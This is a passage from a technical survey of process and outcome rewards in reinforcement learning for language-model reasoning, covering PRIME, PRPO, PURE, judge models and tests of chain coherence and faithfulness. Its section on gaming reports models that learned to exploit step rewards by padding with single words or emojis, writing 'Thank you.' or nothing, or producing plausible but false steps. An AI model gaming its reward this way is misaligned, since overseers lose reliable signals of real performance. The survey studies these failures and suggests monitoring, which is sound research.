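The first part, the process term, sums the rewards of the token and all later tokens, after subtracting the average token reward $\bar r_\phi$ of the other solutions. The factor $\gamma$ can shrink the credit from distant tokens. The second part is the outcome reward $r_o$ minus the average for the other solutions.

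Cui and colleagues compared PRIME with outcome rewards alone, starting from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps and ended 6.9% higher. Each step took 28% longer (680 seconds rather than 531), but PRIME was still about twice as fast overall. After 240 steps, its average score on seven maths and programming tests was 41.0%, compared with 36.9% for outcome rewards.

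That four-point lead comes from a single checkpoint, and the averages are noisy. PRIME scored 36.8% after 80 steps, 36.5% after 160 and 41.0% after 240. PRIME still led by 3.7% in a longer, 800-step run, which is more reassuring. It also led by about 4.4% when the model wrote 16 solutions per question instead of four.

Cui and colleagues got much worse results when they subtracted the reward model's running total from the outcome reward as a baseline than when they added its token rewards. They also found that the reward model had to keep learning during training, because a fixed one became less accurate as the language model's solutions changed.

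*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends PRIME to agents, which take a series of actions in an environment. According to the paper, PRIME as published works only when each outcome is either right or wrong. Its own method scores each whole action and trains the reward model on comparisons between pairs of attempts at the same task.

Like other ORMs, these reward models are trained to treat the flawed desk solution as a success. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) object that implicit rewards also don't make clear how a particular step relates to the outcome. They tested reward models in beam search, which keeps the partial solutions with the best scores and extends them. With 100 samples per question from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an implicit reward model reached 52.6% on a set of MATH problems, compared with 60.1% for an ordinary PRM.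 The implicit model was fixed, though, so this isn't a direct test of PRIME.

Their own reward model reached 64.1%. It predicts $h(t)$, the chance that step $t$ puts the right answer out of reach, given that no earlier step has done so. The reward for the step is $\log(1-h(t))$, and the rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated chance of success. Each reward measures progress on a logarithmic scale, but it can never be positive, so a step can't earn a bonus for cancelling an earlier error. But the flawed desk solution reaches 7, so all three of its steps would be labelled safe in the training data.

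### Mixing outcome and process terms

Training on step scores alone can fail badly. When Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) tried it on a 7-billion-parameter model in *PRPO*, its solutions got shorter until it wrote only meaningless strings. They suspect that the updates penalize early steps that are necessary but score poorly. If ten early tokens each have a weight of −0.2 and a later one has +1, the total is −1, so the update tends to make the whole passage less likely, and the model reaches the good step less often. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematical argument for this is incomplete.

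Adding an outcome term protects steps that lead to right answers, but its effect depends on its size relative to the process term. In the progress scheme, if the outcome contributes 1 to every line of the flawed desk solution and $\alpha$ is 3, the weights are 0.25, 2.875 and 1.375 before subtracting a baseline. With $\alpha = 5$, they are −0.25, 4.125 and 1.625. Only $\alpha = 5$ makes the first false line less likely, but it also boosts the second one more. Setlur and colleagues tested values of $\alpha$ on held-out problems and chose 5 for the smaller model and 3 for the larger. Most values between 0.5 and 6 improved on outcome rewards alone.

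PRIME instead calculates the two terms separately, each with its own baseline, and adds them, because mixing the raw rewards can make training numerically unstable. PRPO also adds two separate terms. It gives a token in a segment with PRM score $r$ the weight

$$A_t = \frac{r-0.5}{0.289} + \big(R-\text{mean}(R)\big)$$

where $R$ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, apart from a penalty for long solutions. The constants are the mean and standard deviation of a score that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

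Suppose a PRM that scores correctness gives the three lines of the flawed desk solution 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60, and half the solutions in the group are right. The outcome term is then +1, and the lines' weights are about −0.56, −0.38 and +1.35. The update discourages the first two lines, which are false, even though the answer is right. Neither an outcome reward nor a progress reward would do this. The result depends on the PRM giving false lines low scores, and a larger outcome term would cancel the penalties.

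Ding and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and tested them on 500 MATH problems. They compared PRPO with ordinary GRPO, with adding a solution's average step score to its outcome reward, and with PURE, an earlier method that relies on the lowest step score.

| Training method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with outcome rewards | 61.2% | 69.8% |
| Average step score added to the outcome reward | 64.0% | 71.0% |
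| PURE | 64.2% | 71.4% |
| PRPO | 64.4% | 72.0% |

For the smaller model, PRPO solved 16 more problems than GRPO and one more than PURE. This is stronger evidence that step scores helped than that PRPO's way of using them is best. Querying the PRM for the scores also raised the time per training step from 46.8 to 80.8 seconds.

Seemingly minor details had much larger effects than the choice of method. PRPO cuts a solution at up to five points where the model was most uncertain about the next token. The model scored 49.8% before training, but when Ding and colleagues cut solutions into equal lengths instead, accuracy fell to 29.8%, and with random cuts it fell to 2.4%. Normalising with the group's own mean and standard deviation worked at first, but accuracy fell to nearly zero from the sixth pass through the data.

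This fragility may help explain why other researchers are less enthusiastic. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) calls PRM results so far mixed. Liu and colleagues conclude that PRMs do no better than ORMs in online reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own fresh samples. They think this is probably because PRMs have too little training data and give noisy scores.

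Wu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ProcessThinker*, avoid a learned PRM by running rollouts during training. They score each step by the success rate of four continuations, average over up to six steps, and combine the result with the answer check:

$$\lambda_{\text{acc}}R_{\text{acc}} + \lambda_{\text{proc}}R_{\text{proc}}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{acc}}+\lambda_{\text{proc}}=1$$

The full reward also has terms for format and the number of steps. Every token in a solution gets the same weight from this reward, so the method ranks whole solutions without singling out steps. That can still help when the answer check gives a flawed solution and a sound one the same score of 1. The flawed desk solution averages 0.71, while a sound one with success chances of 0.9, 0.95 and 1 would average 0.95.

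An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 56.3% on four video question-answering tests before this training. It reached 57.6% with the answer check alone, 57.9% with a balanced mixture and 59.7% with the rollout term alone. This is consistent with the collapse that Ding and colleagues saw, because the rollout scores come from checking final answers, so the reward still depends on the outcome. But with four solutions per question, the method can require up to 96 extra continuations, and Wu and colleagues name this extra computation as its main limitation.

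## How step rewards are gamed and how to limit it

A model trained on step rewards may learn to write too many steps, too few, or steps that look right but are false. Fixing one of these problems can cause another. For example, some methods for preventing extra steps train the model to write almost nothing.

### Padding

Suppose a model writes the flawed desk solution but restates its second step, "25 − 3 = 21", before dividing by 3. The restatement leaves the chance of reaching 7 at 0.875, so a progress reward gives it nothing, but a reward that adds up the step scores rises by 0.875. Ten restatements would add 8.75.

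*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that learned to game its step rewards. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with a reward that combined an answer check with the summed step scores from a process reward model (PRM). Its solutions grew longer and their steps shorter, until some steps were a single word or an emoji. In one solution, "Understand pattern" scored 0.98, an emoji 0.20 and the word "nothing" 0.13. That solution's total was 146, while a correct answer was worth only 5. Because even the worst filler had a positive score, each extra line raised the reward.

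Gao and colleagues tried two repairs. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step score $r_k$ and caps the result at zero. Delta subtracts the next step's score:

$$\text{Clip: } \min(r_k-\eta,\;0) \qquad\qquad \text{Delta: } r_k-r_{k+1}$$

With a threshold of 0.9, Clip turns the restatement's 0.875 into −0.025, so padding slightly lowers the total reward. Under Delta, the last step gets no process reward, because the answer check already covers it, and the second-to-last step keeps its full score. The three lines of the flawed desk solution get −0.625, 0.875 and 0, which add up to 0.25. With the restatement, the rewards are −0.625, 0, 0.875 and 0, which still add up to 0.25.

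Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one, whereas a progress reward subtracts the previous score from the current one. When training credits each step with its own reward and all later rewards, most of the Delta terms cancel, and each step before the last ends up with its own score. The false line "25 − 3 = 21" therefore still gets 0.875. Delta stops the model from collecting that score repeatedly, but it doesn't correct the score itself.

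| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Answer check | 30.6% |
| Answer check and summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Answer check and Clip | 30.3% |
| Answer check and Delta | 30.7% |
| Answer check, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The 11.2% comes from the first of five passes through the data, and performance got worse after that. Clip and Delta prevented the damage, but together they beat the answer check by less than a point. Gao and colleagues report that, across six models, the combination improved on the answer check on every measure except one model's accuracy without random sampling. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still lists both methods as defences against repetition.

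A fixed penalty for each step is less reliable. If the penalty is 0.1 and a filler step scores 0.9, the model still gains 0.8 by adding it. Gao and colleagues tested artificially padded solutions and found that the padded version could still score higher after a length penalty.

Averaging the step scores removes the reward for length itself, but not every reason to pad. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, show that adding $m$ steps with average score $\bar r_{\text{new}}$ to $k$ steps with average score $\bar r$ changes the overall average by

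$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{new}}-\bar r)$$

Padding therefore raises a solution's average score whenever the new steps score above the existing average. The flawed desk solution averages 0.71, and restating its second line raises that to 0.75. When Shihab and colleagues added redundant steps to several thousand chains, the average score from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM rose by more than 10% on 47.6% of them. A PRM trained by the Math-Shepherd method scored the padded chains slightly lower on average, but the scores of 22.4% of them still rose by more than 10%.

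### Using the lowest score

Adding a line to a chain can't raise its lowest step score. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, built their method, PURE, on this fact. If $w$ is the step with the lowest score in a chain of $n$ steps, step $t$ gets the credit

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

The steps before the worst one share its score because they led to it, and the steps after it get nothing. In the desk example, the lowest score is 0.25, for "4 × 6 = 25", and restating the next line doesn't change it, however often the model does so. In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation, a weighted sum of the scores with nearly all the weight on the lowest. At the setting Cheng and colleagues used, the restatement would add about 0.001 to the total, compared with 0.875 in a plain sum.

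A comparison of summed and minimum-based credit on Qwen2.5-Math-7B used a PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K. With summed credit, training collapsed at step 25, even when answer checks supplied part of the reward. The PRM scored planning lines high and wrong calculations low, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. With minimum-based credit, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and reached the same accuracy as answer-based training in about 30% of the steps.

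### Too few steps

Using the minimum step reward has the opposite weakness. Each further step can lower the score but never raise it, so a model can do well by writing very little. Cheng and colleagues eventually saw gaming in every run that relied on the PRM alone, even with minimum-based credit. In one run it began at training step 270, when the PRM reward rose while accuracy fell sharply. The model had learned to write "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the PRM's design. It processes text from left to right, so its score for an opening line can't reflect whether a solution follows.

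Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, got a similar result with another PRM, using the lowest step score as the reward. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 problems, with no answer check. Within 100 steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model's entire output was a sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mistake, so a PRM that checks only for mistakes would not penalize it.

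Checking answers on a small share of the training problems can prevent this. Cheng and colleagues supplied answers for about 800 of their 8,000 problems and used only PRM scores on the rest. Training stayed stable, and the model averaged 53.3% on five maths tests, compared with 48.3% for a model trained with answer checks on all 8,000. That comparison overstates the benefit of combining the two, since 4.5 of the 5 points come from a single test, AMC 2023.

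The choice of baseline can also favour solutions with fewer steps. In one version of PURE, Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average step score from every step. If two solutions had the same total reward, the one with more steps lost more, so the model learned to put its whole solution into one step. Applying the baseline to tokens instead of steps fixed this.

Wu and colleagues discourage short chains directly in ProcessThinker, their method based on rollouts. A solution with $K$ steps, within a permitted range, earns a bonus of

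$$B(K)=\alpha\sqrt{\frac{K-K_{\min}}{K_{\max}-K_{\min}}}$$

Suppose the range is 2 to 6 steps and $\alpha$ is 0.2. Two steps earn no bonus, three earn 0.1 and six earn 0.2. The third step adds half the maximum bonus, and each later step adds less than the one before. A solution outside the range fails the format check and gets no reward, which also limits padding.

A penalty gate keeps the model from collecting the bonus with empty steps. If the answer is wrong, $-B(K)$ replaces the answer reward. If the average success rate of the rollouts is below 0.5, $-B(K)$ replaces the process reward. The weights on these two rewards add up to 1, so for a solution that fails both checks the penalties cancel the bonus exactly:

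$$B(K)-\lambda_{\text{acc}}B(K)-\lambda_{\text{proc}}B(K)=0$$

With equal weights, a solution that fails only one check keeps half the bonus. The bonus depends on the number of steps, not their content, so a model with a right answer could get a larger bonus by splitting one line into two. The flawed desk solution passes both checks because its answer is right and its average is 0.71. Wu and colleagues didn't test the bonus and the gate separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed to their results.

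### Plausible but false steps

A model can also write chains of a sensible length whose steps are wrong but score well. Tiwari and colleagues saw this when they repeated their experiment with a Skywork PRM, which estimates the chance of success. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. The solutions were elaborate and sounded mathematical, but they were flawed.

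To find out how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had another model reword the solutions without changing the mathematics. On AIME 2025 problems, training raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording the solutions written after training lowered it to 0.472. So about 43% of the gain depended on wording. The rest survived rewording, but with accuracy this low it is hard to call it better reasoning. However, AIME problems are very hard for a model this small, so answer-based training might not have raised accuracy much either.

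A PRM learns to recognise errors in solutions written by particular models. If the solver's style changes during training, the PRM must score text unlike its training data, and its scores become less reliable. Training then favours whatever the PRM overrates, which can move the style further from that data. Lightman and colleagues' PRM performed well on new exam questions, but the same solver wrote those solutions, so the test provided little evidence about changes in style.

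In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen PRM on solutions from seven models. Four were ordinary instruction-tuned maths models, and three were reasoning models, which write long chains with frequent self-checks. The PRM was used only during inference, to pick one of five possible continuations that the model wrote at each step. The table gives accuracy without and with the PRM, in per cent.

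| Model | Type | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary | 66 → 69 | 30 → 36 | 24 → 25 |
| Mathstral-7B | Ordinary | 40 → 55 | 17 → 25 | 11 → 16 |
| NuminaMath-7B | Ordinary | 43 → 52 | 19 → 22 | 10 → 15 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | Ordinary | 36 → 48 | 11 → 19 | 11 → 20 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 74 → 73 | 51 → 48 | 34 → 30 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Reasoning | 72 → 70 | 47 → 46 | 15 → 14 |
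| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 54 → 49 | 24 → 42 | 15 → 14 |

The PRM helped the ordinary models on every test. It helped the reasoning models in only one of nine cases, raising the distilled DeepSeek model's score on OlympiadBench from 24% to 42%. Most of the losses in the other cases are small enough to be noise. DeepSeekMath had also been trained with reinforcement learning and still benefited, so Dontsov and colleagues suspect that the long thinking style causes the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

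Dontsov and colleagues also looked inside the PRM for features (patterns of internal activity) that respond mainly to text from reasoning models. Of the 50 they found, 40 responded to formatting, such as spacing and punctuation, and 10 to mathematical content. This fits the idea that the PRM scores unfamiliar chains partly by their appearance, but doesn't prove it, because they selected the features for telling the two kinds of text apart, and formatting is an obvious difference. They didn't test whether removing these features would improve the scores.

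Reinforcement learning can itself produce this style, as it did in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so a PRM that works well at the start of training could become unreliable later. One remedy is to keep updating the reward model, as PRIME does. For an ordinary PRM, that requires new step labels, and DeepSeek objected to PRMs partly because retraining them takes extra resources.

Another remedy is to make the process reward depend on a check that is harder to game. In Liu and colleagues' Posterior-GRPO, a method for programming tasks, the process reward depends on the result of running the code. This stops a model from getting process reward for fluent reasoning that ends in failing code. It wouldn't help with the desk solution, where the reasoning is flawed but the answer is right.

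### What to check during training

Some weaknesses are easy to find before training starts. Shihab and colleagues suggest altering chains with known answers in ways that don't affect their correctness, then checking whether the PRM's scores rise. They added redundant steps, reordered steps that didn't depend on each other, and inserted words such as "clearly". The weak points differed between PRMs. Reordering raised the Math-Shepherd PRM's score by more than 10% on 32.8% of chains, while the Qwen PRM was more sensitive to added steps. Simple automatic defences were only partly effective. Correcting for length can't detect reordering, and taking the lower of the PRM's score and a judge model's score caught only some of the altered chains.

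A PRM can pass these tests and still fail once a model trains against it, so developers should also monitor the training run:

- Compare the PRM reward with answer accuracy on held-out problems. If the reward rises while accuracy stalls or falls, the model is probably gaming the PRM.
- Track the number of steps, the length of each step and the share of solutions cut off at the length limit. Many short steps suggest padding, and a sudden drop to one or two steps suggests the opposite problem. Longer chains can also reflect useful checking, so someone should read a sample before drawing conclusions.
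- Measure repetition, separately for right and wrong answers. Wrong solutions in one of Cheng and colleagues' runs were long and repetitive for some time without doing much harm. Training collapsed only after repetitive solutions with right answers appeared and began to earn rewards.
- Have people or a judge model audit the highest-scoring steps, where gaming is most likely to show. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* used GPT-4o to sort chains by type of error, such as a wrong derivation, a missing step or a contradiction. Judges often accept bad reasoning, so people should recheck some of their verdicts. Neither can catch misconduct that the model leaves out of its chain.

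These measurements work better as warnings than as part of the reward. When Cheng and colleagues stopped rewarding solutions that their repetition measure flagged, the model learned to repeat itself in ways the measure missed.

Developers may also have little time to react. In that run, the first repetitive right answers appeared at step 361, and training collapsed at step 365. Developers who check automatic measures only every 50 steps could easily miss the warning, so it makes sense to compute these measures at every update and keep recent checkpoints to return to.

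## Testing whether the chains become more coherent

A model can earn higher rewards and get more answers right without writing better chains of thought, so researchers have to grade the chains separately. The results depend heavily on who or what does the grading.

### Ways to grade a chain

Many researchers sort the faults in a chain into categories. Samineni and colleagues use four, which they designed not to overlap:

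- a false premise, where the model misreads the problem or assumes something it shouldn't
- a false rule, where it uses the wrong operation or leaves out a necessary step
- a calculator error, such as 4 × 6 = 25
- a format error, where the final answer isn't in the required box

In the desk problem, a chain that divided by four rooms instead of three would rely on a false premise, and one that skipped the subtraction would rely on a false rule.

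Some chains are hard to classify. One example in the grading instructions concerns a galaxy with "8 more solar systems for every planet". The instructions count a solution's use of 9 solar systems per planet as a false premise, although "8 more" could well mean 8 more than one per planet.

Many studies leave the grading to a judge model, whose mistakes can be as large as the effect the study is trying to measure.

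### How far to trust a judge model

Samineni and colleagues had GPT-4o translate each solution into first-order logic, a formal notation for statements and what follows from them, and then assign error categories. On 200 human-labeled solutions, half of them error-free, GPT-4o was right 57.8% of the time. Always answering "no error" would have scored 50%. The translation into logic caused some of the mistakes by hiding format errors.

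Judges can also be too strict. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on solutions with right answers. Qwen3-4B-Instruct caught 97.9% of the flawed ones, but about 31% of the solutions it flagged were sound. Overly strict judges often objected to trivial faults, such as an unsimplified fraction. The larger Qwen3-32B caught fewer of the flawed solutions (90.8%), but only about 15% of those it flagged were sound.

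Judge models can agree with each other without being right. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compares how three judge models and three human annotators scored the comprehensiveness of reasoning about human rights cases. The models agreed with each other more than the humans did (0.41 versus 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement), but each model's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). That average is a noisy standard because the humans agreed so little, so the judge models may be somewhat better than these correlations suggest.

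Judges do better on simple questions. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), a judge had to decide whether a model had mainly tried to solve a maths problem or concluded that it was unsolvable. On 100 chains, the judge agreed with each of two people almost as closely as the two people agreed with each other. Finding a subtle error in a long argument is much harder. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that this is especially true for a judge that can't tell whether the answer is right.

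An imperfect judge can still be useful for comparing models. Suppose a share $q$ of the chains is flawed, and the judge flags a share $s$ of the flawed chains and a share $f$ of the sound ones. It then reports a flaw rate of

$$m = sq + f(1-q)$$

If $s$ is 0.9 and $f$ is 0.1, true flaw rates of 20% and 5% are measured as 26% and 14%. The order is preserved, but the gap shrinks from 15 points to 12. The comparison is reliable only if $s$ and $f$ are the same for both models' chains. A reward that makes chains look tidier could change $s$ and $f$, and the measured flaw rate might then fall even if the true rate doesn't.

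### Requiring a right answer and a valid chain

CoT-Pass@K, the measure that Wen and colleagues proposed, is the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts has both a right answer and a correct chain. Suppose a model writes $G$ solutions to a question, of which $C$ have the right answer and $D$ have both the right answer and a correct chain. The ordinary measure and the stricter one are then

$$\text{Pass@}K = 1-\frac{\binom{G-C}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}} \qquad\qquad \text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1-\frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}$$

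Each fraction is the chance that $K$ solutions, picked at random from the $G$, contain no success. In the earlier group of four desk solutions, two reached 7, but only one of those had a correct chain. Pass@2 is therefore 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83, and CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. The ratio $D/C$ is the share of right answers with correct chains, which is also 0.5 here.

A judge that is too lenient can inflate CoT-Pass@K more as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a model gets a question right 50 times, always by bad reasoning, and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of such chains. The judge then has a 92% chance of accepting at least one. Wen and colleagues therefore ran their judge, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, several times on each chain. They calculated the results in three ways, accepting a chain if it passed any, most or all of the checks. If three checks made independent mistakes,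 requiring a chain to pass all three would cut the 92% to 0.6%. But the same judge is likely to repeat its mistakes, so the real improvement is probably smaller. The trained model scored well on AIME even when chains had to pass every check. Wen and colleagues also checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

### Chains after answer-only training

Samineni and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO and a reward for the final answer only. They then used GPT-4o to look for errors in the model's chains. On problems that only the trained model solved, coherence rose from 0% to about 85%. On problems that both the base and trained models solved, the trained model's coherence reached 96%, higher than the base model's.

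The 0% is true by definition, because a chain counted as coherent only if its answer was right. For the same reason, the experiment couldn't support the paper's claim that training improves coherence even without correct solutions. The comparison on problems that both versions solved is more informative, but it relies on a judge that did only slightly better than always answering "no error". Even a perfect score would mean only that GPT-4o found no error from its list. No formal checker confirmed that the conclusions followed, so the result doesn't establish that the arguments as a whole were valid.

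Ding and colleagues found less improvement in a 7-billion-parameter model. As answer-only training raised its accuracy, the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stayed at around 30%. Sound solutions can still become more common in this case. For example, if accuracy rises from 40% to 60% while that share stays at 30%, right answers with sound reasoning rise from 28% to 42% of all solutions, and right answers with flawed reasoning rise from 12% to 18%.

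Chains may improve least on the questions where the model most needs to improve. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that right answers came with better reasoning on questions that were easy for the model before training. On questions the model failed to learn, its reasoning stayed poor throughout. Faulty reasoning also occurs in models trained on both images and text. In *ContextRL* (2026), 8.9% of about 230,000 sampled responses from such models had right answers but mistaken reasoning.

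### Five rewards on one small model

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* compares step and answer rewards directly, using the same model, data and training method as Samineni and colleagues. The step reward is the share of the model's calculations that match GSM8K's reference solution, with a penalty for chains more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. If only the results of the calculations have to match, the flawed desk solution scores 2/3, because it gets 21 and 7 right. The researchers also tried three mixtures of the two rewards.

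The researchers measured accuracy on 1,319 test questions, but had GPT-4o examine the chains for only 45: 15 easy, 15 medium and 15 hard. GPT-4o examined chains from four of the six models, including the untrained one.

| Reward | Accuracy | Share of valid chains | Deviation from reference length | Share of matching steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 33.1% | 0.56 | 3.00 | 0.79 |
| Process only | 63.7% | 0.22 | 6.49 | 0.64 |
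| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 0.60 | 3.49 | 0.84 |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | – | – | – |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | – | – | – |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 0.40 | 3.64 | 0.77 |

Process rewards led to accuracy ten points higher than outcome rewards did. The gap is too large to come from the choice of test questions, but the researchers trained each model only once, so some of it could be due to luck in training. The untrained model's 33.1% is a poor baseline because that model answered without writing a chain.

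The table doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that process rewards alone also led to more valid steps and chain lengths closer to the reference. Process-only training did worst on all three measures of the chains, including the share of matching steps, which its reward was supposed to increase. The chains' extra length may be partly responsible, since additional steps rarely match the reference and give the model more chances to contradict itself. GPT-4o often found contradictions in the process-only chains, while the outcome-only chains had more wrong derivations and arithmetic mistakes.

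With only 45 questions, the table is also weak evidence for the opposite claim. The scores of 0.22 and 0.40 correspond to 10 and 18 valid chains, a gap of slightly less than two standard errors, which could be due to chance. The 90/10 mixture produced 27 valid chains, nearly four standard errors more than process-only training. This suggests that a small outcome reward can help a lot, but the result needs repeating with more training runs and a better judge. The model is also small, so the result may not apply to larger ones.

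"Valid" in this table is close to what others call coherent, because the researchers mainly looked for contradictions, invalid transformations and unsupported jumps. On one question that required a perimeter of 70 feet, the untrained model multiplied the sides and got 300, which makes the chain invalid but not self-contradictory. The paper also has a column called CoT-Pass@1, but the figures in it are just answer accuracy.

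### Larger and more recent comparisons

Judge models are unnecessary if a program can check the chains. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, first fine-tuned models to write in a fixed format, so that a program could extract and check individual claims. They then trained some models with rewards for the answer and format, and others with an additional reward for correct claims:

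$$R = R_{\text{form}} + R_{\text{acc}} + \lambda \sum_{k} w_k r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the score for claims of type $k$. The weights $w_k$ shift during training towards the types on which the model does worst.

They tested this method on GSM8K and chess. In chess, the model estimates the chance of winning after each of several possible moves and then chooses one. Its chain is consistent if it chooses the move it rated highest.

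| Task and model | Measure | Format training only | Answer rewards | Answer and claim rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B | Right answers | 44.6% | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| | Correct calculations | 63.8% | 65.8% | 90.5% |
| | Answer matches chain | 82.1% | 62.1% | 88.9% |
| Chess, Qwen3-8B | Best move chosen | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| | Move matches analysis | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |
| Chess, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Best move chosen | 21.5% | 54.1% | 54.5% |
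| | Move matches analysis | 97.8% | 31.2% | 98.5% |

In chess, after training with answer rewards, the Llama model contradicted its analysis in nearly 70% of positions, and the Qwen model began to list the same move more than once instead of comparing different ones. On GSM8K, at least 14% of answers were right even though they didn't match the chain's conclusion. This suggests the chain didn't always determine the answer, although only a causal test could show that.

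The claim rewards unsurprisingly improved these measures, since the program checked much the same things during training and testing. The more informative results are that accuracy didn't fall and that answer rewards alone made the chains less consistent. According to the paper's abstract, answer rewards made GSM8K arithmetic worse, but the table shows a small improvement.

Kim and colleagues also had three judge models compare chess chains from models with about the same accuracy. On a five-point scale, Qwen3-8B's chains averaged 3.4 with claim rewards and 2.6 with answer rewards alone. But the answer-only models in this comparison didn't get the format training, so the difference in scores may be partly due to tidier writing.

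*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied whether it helps to attach feedback to particular steps. A judge model compared each solution with a checklist for that problem. One method combined the results into one score for the solution, and the other scored each step separately. Both methods also rewarded right answers, so this comparison did not include answer-only training.

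With an 8-billion-parameter model, step scores raised the share of AIME 2025 solutions with a right answer and no wrong steps from 34.5% (10 of 29) to 46.7% (14 of 30), a gain of only four solutions. Two of the four came from extra right answers (14 instead of 12). The other two came from sounder chains, since two right answers had flawed chains under the single-score method and none did with step scores. Xie and colleagues call this share the "Faithful Reasoning Rate", but it measures whether the chain is valid and doesn't test whether the model relied on it.

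Ding and colleagues' method, FAPO, uses a judge to find solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. These get a reward of 0, while sound solutions get 1 and wrong answers get −1. If a group contains one sound solution, one flawed one and two wrong ones, the average reward is −0.25, so the update favours the flawed solution. If it contains two sound solutions, one flawed one and one wrong one, the average is +0.25, so the update discourages the flawed solution. The model can therefore learn from flawed solutions early on and move away from them as it improves.

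In a 32-billion-parameter model, FAPO lowered the share of right answers with flawed reasoning from 15.5% to 7.1% on AIME 2024 and from 10.9% to 1.7% on AIME 2025. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the share fell only from 45.7% to 42.0%. Accuracy rose slightly on all three. Qwen3-32B identified the flawed reasoning and also labelled the training data for FAPO's judge, so the two may miss the same flaws. People who read 20 right answers per test from each model found flawed chains in 15 of 60 without FAPO and 9 of 60 with it, but this difference could be due to chance.

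Ding and colleagues also tried rewarding the share of steps that were correct before the first error. The model learned to write only the steps it was confident about, which left gaps in its reasoning.

### Readable chains

A valid, coherent chain can still be hard to read. If every second line of the sound desk solution were in Chinese, the logic would be intact, but many English speakers couldn't check it. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the mixed languages in R1-Zero's chains to a base model trained on many languages, especially English and Chinese. R1's reward for keeping to one language is the share of words in that language:

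$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain}}$$

DeepSeek's researchers rewarded the model for the share of words in its chain that were in the right language, so a 200-word chain with 30 words in the wrong language would get 0.85. They report that this reward slightly lowered the model's performance, but they kept it because people prefer readable chains. The reward measures only the language of the words, so a confused chain written entirely in English would get the full reward on an English question.

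Training can also make a model stop reasoning in the user's language. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that, as GRPO training continues, chains gradually revert to the language that dominated pretraining. Performance in languages with little training data fell sharply.

Even chains in the right language can be long and uninformative. When Kim and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on chess with answer rewards and a 2,048-token limit, it often listed legal moves without analysing them. Its chains of 256 to 512 tokens led to the best move 86% of the time, compared with 27% for those over 1,024 tokens, although harder positions may explain part of that gap. With a 1,024-token limit, its chains settled at about 200 tokens, and the model was about as accurate as with the higher limit.

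Xie and colleagues measured how often solutions were repetitive, using signs such as duplicate paragraphs or more than 20 self-correction phrases. The rate was 48.1% for the model trained with a single checklist score and 26.5% for the model trained with step scores. The untrained model had the highest rate, 56.8%, but used hardly any self-correction phrases. The single-score model averaged 25 per solution, so training had changed how its chains repeated themselves.

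## Testing whether the chain produces the answer

A chain can be valid, coherent and easy to read even if the model didn't use it to reach its answer. In the desk problem, for example, the model can copy the 7 from a note and still write the sound three-line solution. Reading the chain wouldn't reveal this, so researchers have to change the chain or the question and see what happens to the answer.

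### Cutting, altering and planting hints

The simplest test is to cut the chain short, make the model answer immediately, and compare that answer with the original. Suppose the original answer is 7. If the model gives 7 the same probability before it has written any of the chain, the chain probably didn't produce the answer. However, a chain may reach 7 in its third line and then check it for ten more lines. Most cuts would leave that answer unchanged, even though the first three lines produced it.

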